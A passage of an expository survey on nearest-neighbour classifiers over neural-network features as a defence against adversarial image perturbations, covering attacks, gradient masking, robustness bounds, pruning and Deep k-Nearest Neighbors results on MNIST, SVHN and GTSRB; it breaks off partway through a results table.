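# Nearest-neighbour classification on learned features as a defence against adversarial examples

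## Adversarial examples, nearest neighbours and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Typically, an attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then gives it a different label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in image classifiers in 2013, and researchers have proposed defences against it ever since. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, put the literature at more than 3,000 papers and complained that it is often unclear which defences improve robustness and which only make models look more robust than they are under the usual attacks.

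Nearest-neighbour classification on learned features is one family of these defences. It discards the last layer of a neural network and labels an input by finding the most similar examples in a stored collection. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, reported that such a system withstood larger changes to images than the best earlier defences on two standard image sets. A year later, they reported a much less favourable result using a stronger attack. Whether the 2019 robustness was real depends on how thoroughly the defence had been tested, so the methods of measurement matter here as much as the defence.

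### The attacker's problem

Call the input x, its correct label y and the change δ (a list of numbers, one for each pixel value). Networks learn by reducing a loss L, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The attacker works in the opposite direction and looks for a small change that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

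Here ‖δ‖ is a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest size the attacker may use. The two most common norms in the literature are the l2 norm, which is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, and the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value.

In a grey image of four pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), raising every pixel by 0.1 produces a change with an l-infinity norm of 0.1 and an l2 norm of √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. Raising only one pixel by 0.2 gives the same l2 norm but an l-infinity norm of 0.2. An l-infinity budget of 0.1 therefore allows the faint change to the whole image but not the stronger change to one pixel, while an l2 budget of 0.2 allows both. Neither norm captures what people see, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*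 that no distance metric is a perfect measure of perceptual similarity. Researchers use these two norms largely because earlier work did.

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and is allowed to do. Most work in this area assumes a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the classifier. For a defence with a neighbour search, that includes the network's weights, the stored examples, the number of neighbours and the distance measure. A black-box attacker knows less, and may see only the labels that the classifier returns. An attack is called targeted if it has to produce one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label counts as success.

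Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change within the budget. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, write it, for a classifier f and N test images, as

(1/N) Σᵢ min over ‖v‖ < ε of [f(xᵢ + v) = yᵢ]

where the bracket equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum makes this a strict standard: one successful change anywhere in the permitted region counts as a failure for that image.

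### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the usual budgets

Most experiments on these defences use two small image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains 28 × 28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as dog, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. MNIST is by far the easier task, and results on it often fail to carry over to harder datasets.

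With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual l-infinity budget on MNIST is 0.3. Changes of that size are easy to see, but the digits stay legible because they are nearly black and white. A budget above 0.5 would make no sense, since the attacker could turn every image a uniform grey. On CIFAR-10 the usual l-infinity budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each one by up to eight. For l2 changes on CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues use a budget of 0.5 in their public leaderboard of robust models.

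The two CIFAR-10 budgets are not interchangeable. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 makes a change of l2 length

√(3,072 × (8/255)²) = √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.43 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74

so every change within the l-infinity budget has an l2 length of at most 1.74. The reverse fails, because an l2 budget of 1.74 also covers changes that pile up on a few pixels. Even the smaller l2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times what the l-infinity budget allows. Spread evenly over the whole image, though, the same 0.5 buys little more than two steps out of 255 per value. A robust accuracy quoted without its norm and its budget is close to meaningless.

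### Nearest neighbours and learned features

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN) needs no training in the usual sense. It keeps a reference set of labelled examples, normally the training set, and handles a new input in three steps:

1. Compute the distance from the input to every stored example, usually the Euclidean distance.
2. Pick the k stored examples with the smallest distances.
3. Return the label that most of those k examples carry.

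With k = 1 the classifier, now called 1-NN, simply copies the label of the closest example.

The weak point of kNN is its distance measure. On raw pixels, an image of a frog on a dark leaf may be closer to one of a dark truck than to one of a frog on sand, and kNN has performed poorly on high-dimensional data of this sort. Neural networks do much better. A classification network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms the list of numbers produced by the previous one. The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit. Removing the end of the chain leaves a feature extractor, a function that turns an image into a vector of features. If training has gone well, images of the same class lie near each other in this feature space, even when their pixels differ greatly.

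Sitawarin and Wagner's hybrid classifies images by a nearest-neighbour vote, using a neural network's features to measure distance. They freeze a trained network, pass every training image through it and store the features. To classify a new image, they extract its features in the same way and take a vote among the 75 closest stored vectors. They argue that robust networks lose accuracy because a network that barely reacts to small changes in its input cannot easily give sharply different outputs to two similar images of different classes. A neighbour vote does not need a sharp change in the features, because the right neighbours only have to be a little closer than the wrong ones.

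### Two standard attacks

Both attacks rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which records how much the loss would rise for a tiny increase in each pixel value. The crudest use of it, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, and stops there. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

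where α is the step size and Π is a projection that pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can restart it many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, but the final losses were nearly all alike. From this they conjectured that no attack which uses only gradients would do much better than PGD.

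PGD works at a fixed budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead looks for the smallest change that succeeds. For a target class t, its l2 version solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(largest logit of any other class − logit of t, −κ)

When κ is 0, f falls to zero once the target class's logit is at least as high as every other logit. A larger κ pushes the attack towards a more confident misclassification. The constant c balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed, and Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest value that works. They also express the pixel values through a tanh function to keep them between 0 and 1, because clipping could leave the optimisation stuck.

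The mean perturbation norm is the average size of the changes that such an attack finds over the test set. It describes a classifier without reference to any one budget, but doesn't show how accuracy falls as the budget grows. When Sitawarin and Wagner attacked a plain convolutional network on MNIST, with no neighbour search, the mean l2 norm was 1.47. Accuracy was 78% against changes of length up to 1, 14% up to 2 and 1% up to 3. An ordinary network on CIFAR-10 is far more fragile. The mean was 0.21, and an l2 budget of 0.5 reduced accuracy from 93% to 3%.

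### Training on attacks

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

minimise over θ the average of [maximise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε the loss L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The algorithm runs PGD on each batch of training images against the current network, then updates the weights on the altered images. The network has to be large. In the experiments, small ones ended up predicting the same class for every image. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts, whereas one-step FGSM cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The method worked less well on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under 20-step PGD was 45.8% and clean accuracy fell to 87.3%, from 95.2% with ordinary training.

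That loss of clean accuracy is the starting point for TRADES, the method of Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error (the share of images that fail the robust-accuracy standard) into two parts. Natural error counts the images that the classifier already gets wrong. Boundary error counts the images that it gets right but that lie within ε of a place where its decision flips. The two can pull against each other. Suppose the inputs are points on a line and the true label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows every stripe has no natural error, yet an attacker can defeat it everywhere; one that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time and cannot be pushed any lower. TRADES gives each part its own term:

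minimise the average of [L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · maximise over x′ within ε of x the loss L(f(x), f(x′))]

The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on a clean image and on its worst altered copy, without using the true label. Increasing 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, the same increase lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

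### Robustness found by attack and robustness proved

All these robust accuracies were measured with attacks. A successful attack proves that the classifier is vulnerable at that image, but a failed one does not prove that it is robust there, since another attack might have succeeded. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Likewise, the measured mean perturbation norm is too large whenever the attack misses the smallest change that would fool the classifier.

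Results for a single TRADES network on CIFAR-10, all at a budget of 0.031, show how loose such a bound can be. Zhang and colleagues measured 81.2% accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner attack and 56.6% under 20-step PGD. Croce and colleagues later measured 53.1% with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Two of the four are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one searches for the smallest successful change, and one is a black-box attack that needs no gradients. Each runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The mixture helps because one kind of attack fails almost completely against some classifiers, and because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack gave 44.0%,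 less than two points below their own figure, so their conjecture about PGD has held up fairly well for that kind of model.

A certificate is a proved lower bound on the size of the change needed to alter a prediction, so no future attack can overturn it. If a proof covers every change of length up to 0.9 at some image and an attack succeeds there with a change of length 1.8, the smallest successful change has a length between the two. Finding that length exactly is usually infeasible, and Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Certificates also tend to understate robustness badly, especially for networks that weren't trained with the proof in mind.

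### Gradient masking

The most deceptive errors in measuring robustness come from gradient masking, where a defence makes the attack fail but leaves the classifier as vulnerable as before. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack follow gradients, so if the gradients are zero, random or misleading, the search fails and the model looks safer than it is.

Defensive distillation, an early case, trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the unmodified attacks failed because distillation enlarges the inputs to the softmax, the final step that converts logits to probabilities. After they shrank those inputs and made two other minor changes, a standard attack reached its target class on 96.4%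 of images.

The problem turned out to be common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference, ICLR 2018, and found that seven relied on gradients that were broken by design. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Their paper lists symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious:

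- one-step attacks do better than iterative ones;
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient search misses;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Neighbour-based defences are prone to this problem because a majority vote stays constant as the input moves, then jumps when one neighbour displaces another. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. RobustBench excludes classifiers with zero gradients because no standard test for them is reliable. They have to be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence with full knowledge of it. Athalye and colleagues give a general method, which runs the real classifier forwards but computes the gradient through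 a smooth approximation of the part that has no usable gradient. Attacks on kNN likewise replace the vote with a smooth function of the distances.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) built one of their hybrids on a network adversarially trained against l-infinity changes, and it at first looked very robust to their gradient attack. They suspected gradient masking and tried a slow black-box attack that uses only the returned labels. On the first hundred test images, this attack found much smaller changes, with a mean l2 norm of about 2.0. Their other hybrids passed the same check, though it used only one alternative attack and a hundred images. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) used a better gradient attack and found that a weaker one could make all three kinds of hybrid they examined look falsely robust.

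## Why a nearest-neighbour classifier can resist small changes, and when it does not

Without the neural network, a hybrid is a search for the closest stored examples. Even on raw inputs, this search guarantees something an ordinary network does not, which is that an input's label cannot change until the input has moved a certain distance. Two measured distances are enough to calculate a lower bound on how far that is. Whether the bound is large enough to be useful depends on how far apart the classes are, how many examples the reference set holds and how many neighbours vote.

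### The half-margin bound

Let x be an input that a 1-NN classifier labels correctly. Call its distance to the nearest example of the right class a, and its distance to the nearest example of any wrong class b. The 1-NN margin is b − a. An attacker now adds a change δ. By the triangle inequality, moving a point by ‖δ‖ alters its distance to any fixed point by at most ‖δ‖. After the change, therefore:

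- the nearest right-class example is at most a + ‖δ‖ away;
- every wrong-class example is at least b − ‖δ‖ away.

The label stays the same as long as a + ‖δ‖ < b − ‖δ‖, which rearranges to ‖δ‖ < (b − a)/2, or half the margin.

Hagai and Weiss apply this bound to two classes whose closest members are a distance D apart. A training image is its own nearest neighbour, so a = 0 and 1-NN resists every change shorter than D/2. For a test image, a is not zero, and they prove the same guarantee only in the limit of an infinitely large training set. Getting close to that limit can require a very large training set, because if the data vary in m independent directions, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes about 2ᵐ times as many examples.

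The proof works for any norm, as long as the search and the attacker use the same one. If the search uses Euclidean distance and the attacker has an l-infinity budget, the guarantee weakens as the number of pixels grows. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows changes of Euclidean length up to 1.74, so an image needs a margin of about 3.5 for the guarantee to hold.

### The exact distance to the boundary

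Half the margin is usually too pessimistic. It allows for a change that moves x directly away from the right-class example and directly towards the wrong-class one, which is possible only if x lies on the straight line between them. With just two stored examples, z of the right class and z′ of the wrong class, the exact distance is easy to find. The label flips where the altered input is equally far from both:

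‖x + δ − z′‖² = ‖x + δ − z‖²

Expanding the squares and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

2δ · (z′ − z) = ‖x − z′‖² − ‖x − z‖²

This describes a flat boundary, the perpendicular bisector of the line from z to z′. The shortest δ that reaches it runs parallel to that line, and its length is

(‖x − z′‖² − ‖x − z‖²) / (2‖z − z′‖)

Suppose x is a = 3 away from z and b = 5 away from z′, and the two examples are 6 apart. Half the margin is (5 − 3)/2 = 1. The exact distance is (25 − 9)/12 ≈ 1.33, a third more. In general, the exact distance is half the margin multiplied by (a + b)/‖z − z′‖, which is at least 1 by the triangle inequality.

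A real reference set holds thousands of points, and the nearest wrong-class point isn't always the most dangerous one. Suppose the earlier example also had a wrong-class point 5.1 from x, on the opposite side from z and therefore 8.1 from z. The distance from x to the new bisector would be (26.01 − 9)/16.2 = 1.05, so this point would be a bigger threat than the nearer one. Extra right-class points make an attack harder, because the altered input must end up closer to some wrong-class point than to every right-class point.

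Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, combine these two effects in a bound for the whole set. For each wrong-class example, they compute the distance from x to its bisector with every right-class example and keep the largest, since the attacker has to cross all of those bisectors. They then take the smallest of these distances, since the attacker can choose which wrong-class example to approach. The bound is never below half the margin. For a vote among K neighbours, with K odd, they use the (K + 1)/2-th largest and smallest values instead of the largest and smallest. The computation for one input grows with the square of the number of stored examples, whatever K is.

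For 1-NN, the smallest successful change can be computed exactly. For each wrong-class example, we find the shortest δ that satisfies all the bisector conditions at once, and the shortest of these is the answer. Each search is a convex quadratic programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. Wang, Liu and colleagues published the first algorithm to do this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019). On raw inputs, there is therefore no need to estimate the robustness of 1-NN with attacks, which may be too weak to find the smallest change.

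### Voronoi cells and data on thin surfaces

The Voronoi cell of a stored example is the set of all points closer to it than to any other stored example. Under Euclidean distance, each cell is convex with flat sides, and together the cells fill the whole space. The region a 1-NN classifier assigns to a class is the union of the cells around that class's examples, so an attacker has to push an input out of that union to change the predicted class.

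Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, argue that the shape of these cells suits data such as images. They start from the manifold hypothesis that real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so each class lies on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible pixel values. The number of dimensions left over is the codimension, and an attacker can step off the surface from any point in any of those leftover directions. An earlier version of the framework, *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), also stressed codimension, whereas previous work had attributed adversarial examples to the total number of input dimensions.

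If the training points of one class densely cover a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, each point's Voronoi cell is a narrow column perpendicular to the sheet, because neighbouring points bound the cell on its sides but not in front or behind. If the other class lies on a second, parallel sheet, the columns from the two sheets meet halfway between them. An input that leaves its sheet at a right angle therefore stays in a cell of the correct class until it has crossed half the gap.

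Suppose each class lies on its own flat sheet, the two sheets are 2 apart, and an attacker can move an input by up to 0.5. An input pushed 0.5 straight towards the other sheet is still 1.5 from it. The nearest-neighbour classifier therefore labels it correctly if a training example of its own class lies within 1.5, so that example can be up to √(1.5² − 0.5²) ≈ 1.41 away along the sheet. A method that guarantees the right label only within a ball of radius 1 around each training example needs one within √(1² − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87 along the sheet. The ratio between these distances is about 1.63 and compounds with every dimension of the sheet, so the ball method needs roughly 18,000 times as many examples for a 20-dimensional sheet.

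Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. Suppose the data for each class lie on a surface. Let R be the smallest distance from the data to any point equally close to two classes, and let the attacker move an input by at most ε, where ε < R. The altered input is then at most ε from its own class's surface and at least 2R − ε from any other. If every point on each surface is within s of a stored example of its class, the altered input is at most ε + s from a stored example of the correct class. 1-NN is therefore robust whenever s ≤ 2(R − ε), while the ball method needs s ≤ R − ε.

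The argument depends heavily on four assumptions: the surfaces of different classes do not touch, every label is certain, test images lie on the surfaces, and the stored examples cover the surfaces densely. Nobody has shown that 50,000 photographs cover the surfaces of CIFAR-10 at anything close to the required density. The ball method is also a pessimistic model of adversarial training, since a real network can generalise beyond the balls it trained on. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's test with two parallel planes, an adversarially trained network had an average accuracy over a range of budgets of 0.94 at codimension 10 and still 0.87 at codimension 500. Training over Voronoi cells instead of balls raised these figures to 0.99 and 0.92.

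### Where classes overlap

A nearest-neighbour classifier may not resist small changes when the same input can carry either label, because of noise, labelling errors or real ambiguity. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) study two-class problems of this kind in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*. They define an input's robustness radius as the distance to the nearest point with a different predicted label. They prove that, for any fixed k, the robustness radius of kNN at an input shrinks towards zero as the training set grows if the probability of each label there is strictly between 0 and 1 and varies continuously around it.

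When some labels are wrong at random, more data makes the classifier more fragile. Suppose 5% of the labels in some region are wrong. With k = 5, a vote goes wrong if at least three of the five neighbours have wrong labels, which happens about once in 860 independent votes. With enough examples, even a tiny ball around the input will contain thousands of separate groups of five neighbours. Some of those groups will almost certainly vote the wrong way, and the attacker needs to reach only one. Measuring accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because at the same noise level 1-NN still agrees with about 90% of labels in the limit of unlimited data, even though its robustness radius goes to zero.

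Increasing k, the number of neighbours that vote, averages out noise in the labels, but robustness requires this to happen at all points near the input at once. For accuracy, k only has to grow without limit while k/n shrinks to zero, where n is the number of examples. For robustness, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri require k on the order of √(d n log n), where d is the number of input dimensions. With k that large, there is a high probability that every ball containing k examples has an average label close to its expected value. The vote then agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate one possible for the distribution, at all points near the input except where the two labels are almost equally likely, so kNN becomes robust wherever the Bayes-optimal classifier is.

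On MNIST, n = 60,000 and d = 784 give

√(784 × 60,000 × ln 60,000) ≈ 22,700

Up to a constant, the theorem requires that many neighbours, which is more than a third of the training set. Each digit has only about 6,000 training images, so most of the neighbours would have to come from the wrong classes. Sitawarin and Wagner's hybrid uses 75 neighbours, far too few for this guarantee. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri leave open whether so many neighbours are necessary.

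How much this matters for images depends on whether their classes overlap. The same analysis shows that kNN is robust well inside regions where the label is certain, which fits Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's result. Hagai and Weiss think it is right to assume separated classes for the usual budgets, since researchers choose those budgets so that no permitted change alters the true class. That seems reasonable for the images themselves, but it does not cover mistakes in the reference set. A single mislabelled example creates a wrong-class cell in the middle of the right class, and 1-NN gives every input in that cell the wrong label.

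### Removing training examples

If examples of opposite classes lie too close together, a defender can delete some of them. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri do this in their modified 1-NN, which has a target radius r and works in four steps:

1. For each training example, average the labels of a moderate number of its neighbours. Assign a confident label only if the average is far enough from an even split.
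2. Mark the example for keeping if its own label matches the confident label and all training examples within r have that same confident label.
3. Find the largest subset of the training set that contains every marked example and has no two examples of opposite classes within r of each other.
4. Run ordinary 1-NN on that subset.

The threshold was strict in the experiments. With 2,000 training examples, the formula requires about 157 neighbours, more than 95% of which must agree. The final classifier still uses only one neighbour, so it avoids this large vote. The modified version beat plain 1-NN at every attack size on a synthetic two-dimensional set and on a set of seven measurements of abalone shells. On MNIST images of 1 and 7, it was slightly worse than plain 1-NN against small changes and better against large ones. The attacks were simple and can miss the smallest successful change,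 so the accuracies are probably too high.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, drop the confidence step. Their adversarial pruning deletes the fewest examples needed to leave every two examples of different classes at least 2r apart. They draw a graph with a point for each example and a line between any two examples of different classes that are less than 2r apart, and look for the smallest set of points whose removal leaves no lines. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm solves this efficiently. With three or more classes, the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

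Suppose a test image is a distance a from a retained example of its own class. Pruning ensures that every retained wrong-class example is at least 2r from that example, and so at least 2r − a from the image. The margin is then at least 2r − 2a, so by the half-margin bound no change shorter than r − a can alter the label. Pruning guarantees nothing for an image further than r from every retained example of its class, and in high dimensions many images may be that far away.

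Yang and colleagues also define an r-optimal classifier, which maximises the probability that an input gets the right label and keeps it under every change shorter than r. The Bayes-optimal classifier maximises accuracy alone, and its boundary may lie right beside many inputs. To build the r-optimal classifier, one chooses regions for the classes that are at least 2r apart and make an input as likely as possible to fall in the region for its own class. Pruning approximates this classifier by solving the same problem with the training examples in place of the true distribution.

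They tested 1-NN on nine two-class datasets, measuring the average l-infinity size of the smallest change that altered a correct label. They computed this change exactly for the pruned classifier, so these results don't depend on the strength of an attack. Pruning multiplied the average by 4.69 on a diabetes dataset and by 4.38 on a forest-cover dataset, but by only 1.39 on MNIST images of 1 and 7 compressed to 25 features with principal component analysis. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's method multiplied it by 1.06 on the same MNIST images. Adding adversarial examples to the training set made 1-NN less robust on eight of the nine datasets. The averages include only inputs that each classifier labels correctly, so they don't show how much pruning reduces accuracy.

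### Why attacks call for more smoothing

Pruning and large votes both smooth the decision boundary. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, work out how much smoothing an attack of size r calls for in two-class problems. They measure every classifier against the ordinary error rate of the Bayes-optimal classifier. Ordinary excess risk is the extra error on unaltered inputs, and adversarial excess risk is the extra error when an attacker may move each input by up to r. Their third quantity, the boundary susceptibility probability, is the chance that a random input has both predicted labels within distance r of it. For every classifier and every distribution,

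½ (ordinary excess + susceptibility) ≤ adversarial excess ≤ ordinary excess + susceptibility

The proof treats each input separately. If the prediction is constant within r of the input, the attacker cannot change it, so the two kinds of excess risk are equal. If the classifier predicts both labels within r, the attacker can produce an error whichever label is true. The best possible classifier errs at most half the time on any input, so the adversarial excess in this case is between ½ and 1. Averaging over all inputs gives the result. For example, a classifier with an ordinary excess of 0.02 and a susceptibility of 0.10 has an adversarial excess between 0.06 and 0.12.

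From this Zhang, Peng and Yang derive minimax rates, which describe how fast the worst-case excess can fall for the best possible method. Let β measure how smoothly the probability of a label changes across the input space, and let α measure how rarely inputs fall where the two labels are about equally likely. If β is the same in every direction and αβ < 1, the best rate is of the order of

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

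More data reduces the first term but not the second, which remains even if the distribution is fully known. When αβ > 1, the second term is proportional to r. If smoothness differs between directions, the least smooth direction determines the second term.

Their classifier divides the input space into boxes, fits a polynomial to the labels in each box and predicts the class the polynomial indicates, so it is not kNN. It reaches the best rate only if the boxes are at least about r^(1/(β+1)) wide, which is larger than r. With β = 1 and r = 0.01, that means averaging over a width of at least about 0.1, ten times the size of the attack. The natural counterpart for kNN is a larger k, but the theorem on rates does not establish this.

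The extra smoothing can reduce accuracy. Zhang, Peng and Yang show that for some attack sizes no classifier can have both the best ordinary rate and the best adversarial rate. In one of their examples, requiring the best ordinary rate increases the adversarial excess by a factor of order n^(1/24). This factor grows slowly and, ignoring the constant, is still below 2 at a million examples.

They also compared methods on 569 breast-cancer cases with three features each, averaging the test error over 17 attack sizes. The polynomial classifier had an error of 6.4%, and networks trained with PGD and TRADES had 6.8% and 7.0%. The two neighbour-based defences, pruned kNN and the modified 1-NN, had the highest errors, at 8.9% and 9.6%, even though neighbour methods ought to do well with only three features.

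The theory transfers poorly to images. It assumes that inputs occur throughout the space with a density bounded away from zero, whereas Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model them as lying on thin surfaces. The dimension d also appears in the exponent, so the first term shrinks slowly as examples are added when d is large. With β = 1, α = ½ and d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, 60,000 examples would reduce that term by only about 2% compared with a single example.

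### Raw pixels as a measure of similarity

For natural images, a more basic obstacle is that pixel distance works poorly for classification. Hagai and Weiss ran 1-NN on all 45 pairs of classes in MNIST and all 45 in CIFAR-10. Average clean accuracy was 99.6% on the MNIST pairs but only 75.1% on the CIFAR-10 pairs, where guessing would score about 50%. So on average, 1-NN misclassifies about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images without any attack, and the half-margin bound does not protect them.

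Euclidean distance compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same position. If a checkerboard of one-pixel squares the size of a CIFAR-10 image shifts sideways by one pixel, every value flips between 0 and 1. The distance between the two images is then √3,072 ≈ 55.4, the largest possible, although a viewer would hardly notice the shift. Brightening a whole photograph by 0.1 moves it 5.5, more than three times as far as the usual l-infinity budget allows. Photographs of the same kind of object differ by shifts and lighting changes like these, so the distance to the right class is often about as large as the distance to the wrong one, and the margin is small or negative.

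Hagai and Weiss do not recommend 1-NN on pixels for classifying images, and suggest searching for neighbours in other feature spaces. A trained network can supply such a space, but a distance learned for accuracy is not necessarily robust. Wang, Liu and colleagues studied distances learned through a linear transformation of the input, and found that standard methods for learning them can make a nearest-neighbour classifier less robust than it is with plain Euclidean distance. With learned features, the half-margin bound applies to movement in the feature space, and a small change to the pixels can move the features a long way.

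## How the neighbour search is attached to a neural network

A trained network's features can place images of the same kind close together where raw pixels do not. Every hybrid freezes a trained network, stores its features for every reference image, and labels a new input using the stored examples whose features are closest to its own. The defender has to choose which layer's features to use, how to measure distance and how many neighbours, k, to consult. The defender can then add or delete reference examples or change k without retraining the network. However, the system has to keep a vector for every reference image and search through them for each prediction, whereas an ordinary network no longer needs its training images once training ends.

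Sitawarin and Wagner's hybrid is the simplest version. Their MNIST network has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and a final linear layer that outputs the ten logits. They drop the linear layer and search the output of the third convolutional layer, which they found balances clean accuracy and robustness well. That output represents each image as a vector of 128 numbers instead of 784 pixel values. They took the architecture and k = 75 from an earlier hybrid that searches every layer.

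### A search at every layer

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) proposed DkNN, a method that uses the training data to check how a network reaches its prediction. An adversarial image is close to its own class in pixel space but ends up in the wrong class at the output, so some layer in between must have moved it. DkNN finds the 75 training images nearest to the input at each layer and looks for disagreement among their labels.

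For each candidate label j, DkNN computes the nonconformity α(x, j), which is the number of neighbours across all layers whose label is not j. The MNIST network's four layers give 300 neighbours in total, so α(x, j) ranges from 0, when all of them have label j, to 300, when none does.

A raw count is hard to interpret, because even ordinary images have some neighbours from other classes. Papernot and McDaniel therefore set aside 750 labelled images that they used neither to train the network nor to test it, and computed the nonconformity of each with its true label. For a new input, they calculate

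pⱼ(x) = share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least α(x, j)

DkNN predicts the label with the largest p. The credibility of the prediction is that largest p, and its confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p.

Suppose an attacker alters an image of a 4 so that the network reads it as a 9, and the search finds these neighbours:

| Label | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Total | Nonconformity |
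|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 80 | 220 |
| 9 | 10 | 25 | 68 | 75 | 178 | 122 |

If 15 of the 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of at least 122, and 3 have one of at least 220, then p is 0.02 for label 9 and 0.004 for label 4. DkNN predicts 9, with a confidence of 0.996 and a credibility of 0.02. The confidence is high because every other label has a p of at most 0.004, but the low credibility means that the training data hardly support a 9 either. An unaltered 4 with 285 neighbours of its own class has a nonconformity of 15, and if 300 calibration images score at least that, its credibility is 0.40.

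The calibration step does not correct wrong answers. Because p never rises as nonconformity grows, the predicted label is, apart from ties, the one with the most neighbours across all layers. Credibility can only flag a prediction as suspect, and someone then has to decide which predictions to reject. Clean inputs resemble the calibration images, so their credibility is spread widely between 0 and 1. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) measured a mean of 0.66 on clean MNIST images with their own implementation in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*. Rejecting every prediction with credibility below 0.1 would also reject up to about a tenth of clean inputs.

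### What Papernot and McDaniel measured

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on MNIST, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). Adding the search barely changed clean accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB. They then attacked the underlying networks with FGSM, with the basic iterative method (BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps) and with the l2 Carlini-Wagner attack, and passed the resulting images to DkNN:

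| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy of network alone | Accuracy of DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM, ε = 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM, ε = 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM, ε = 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
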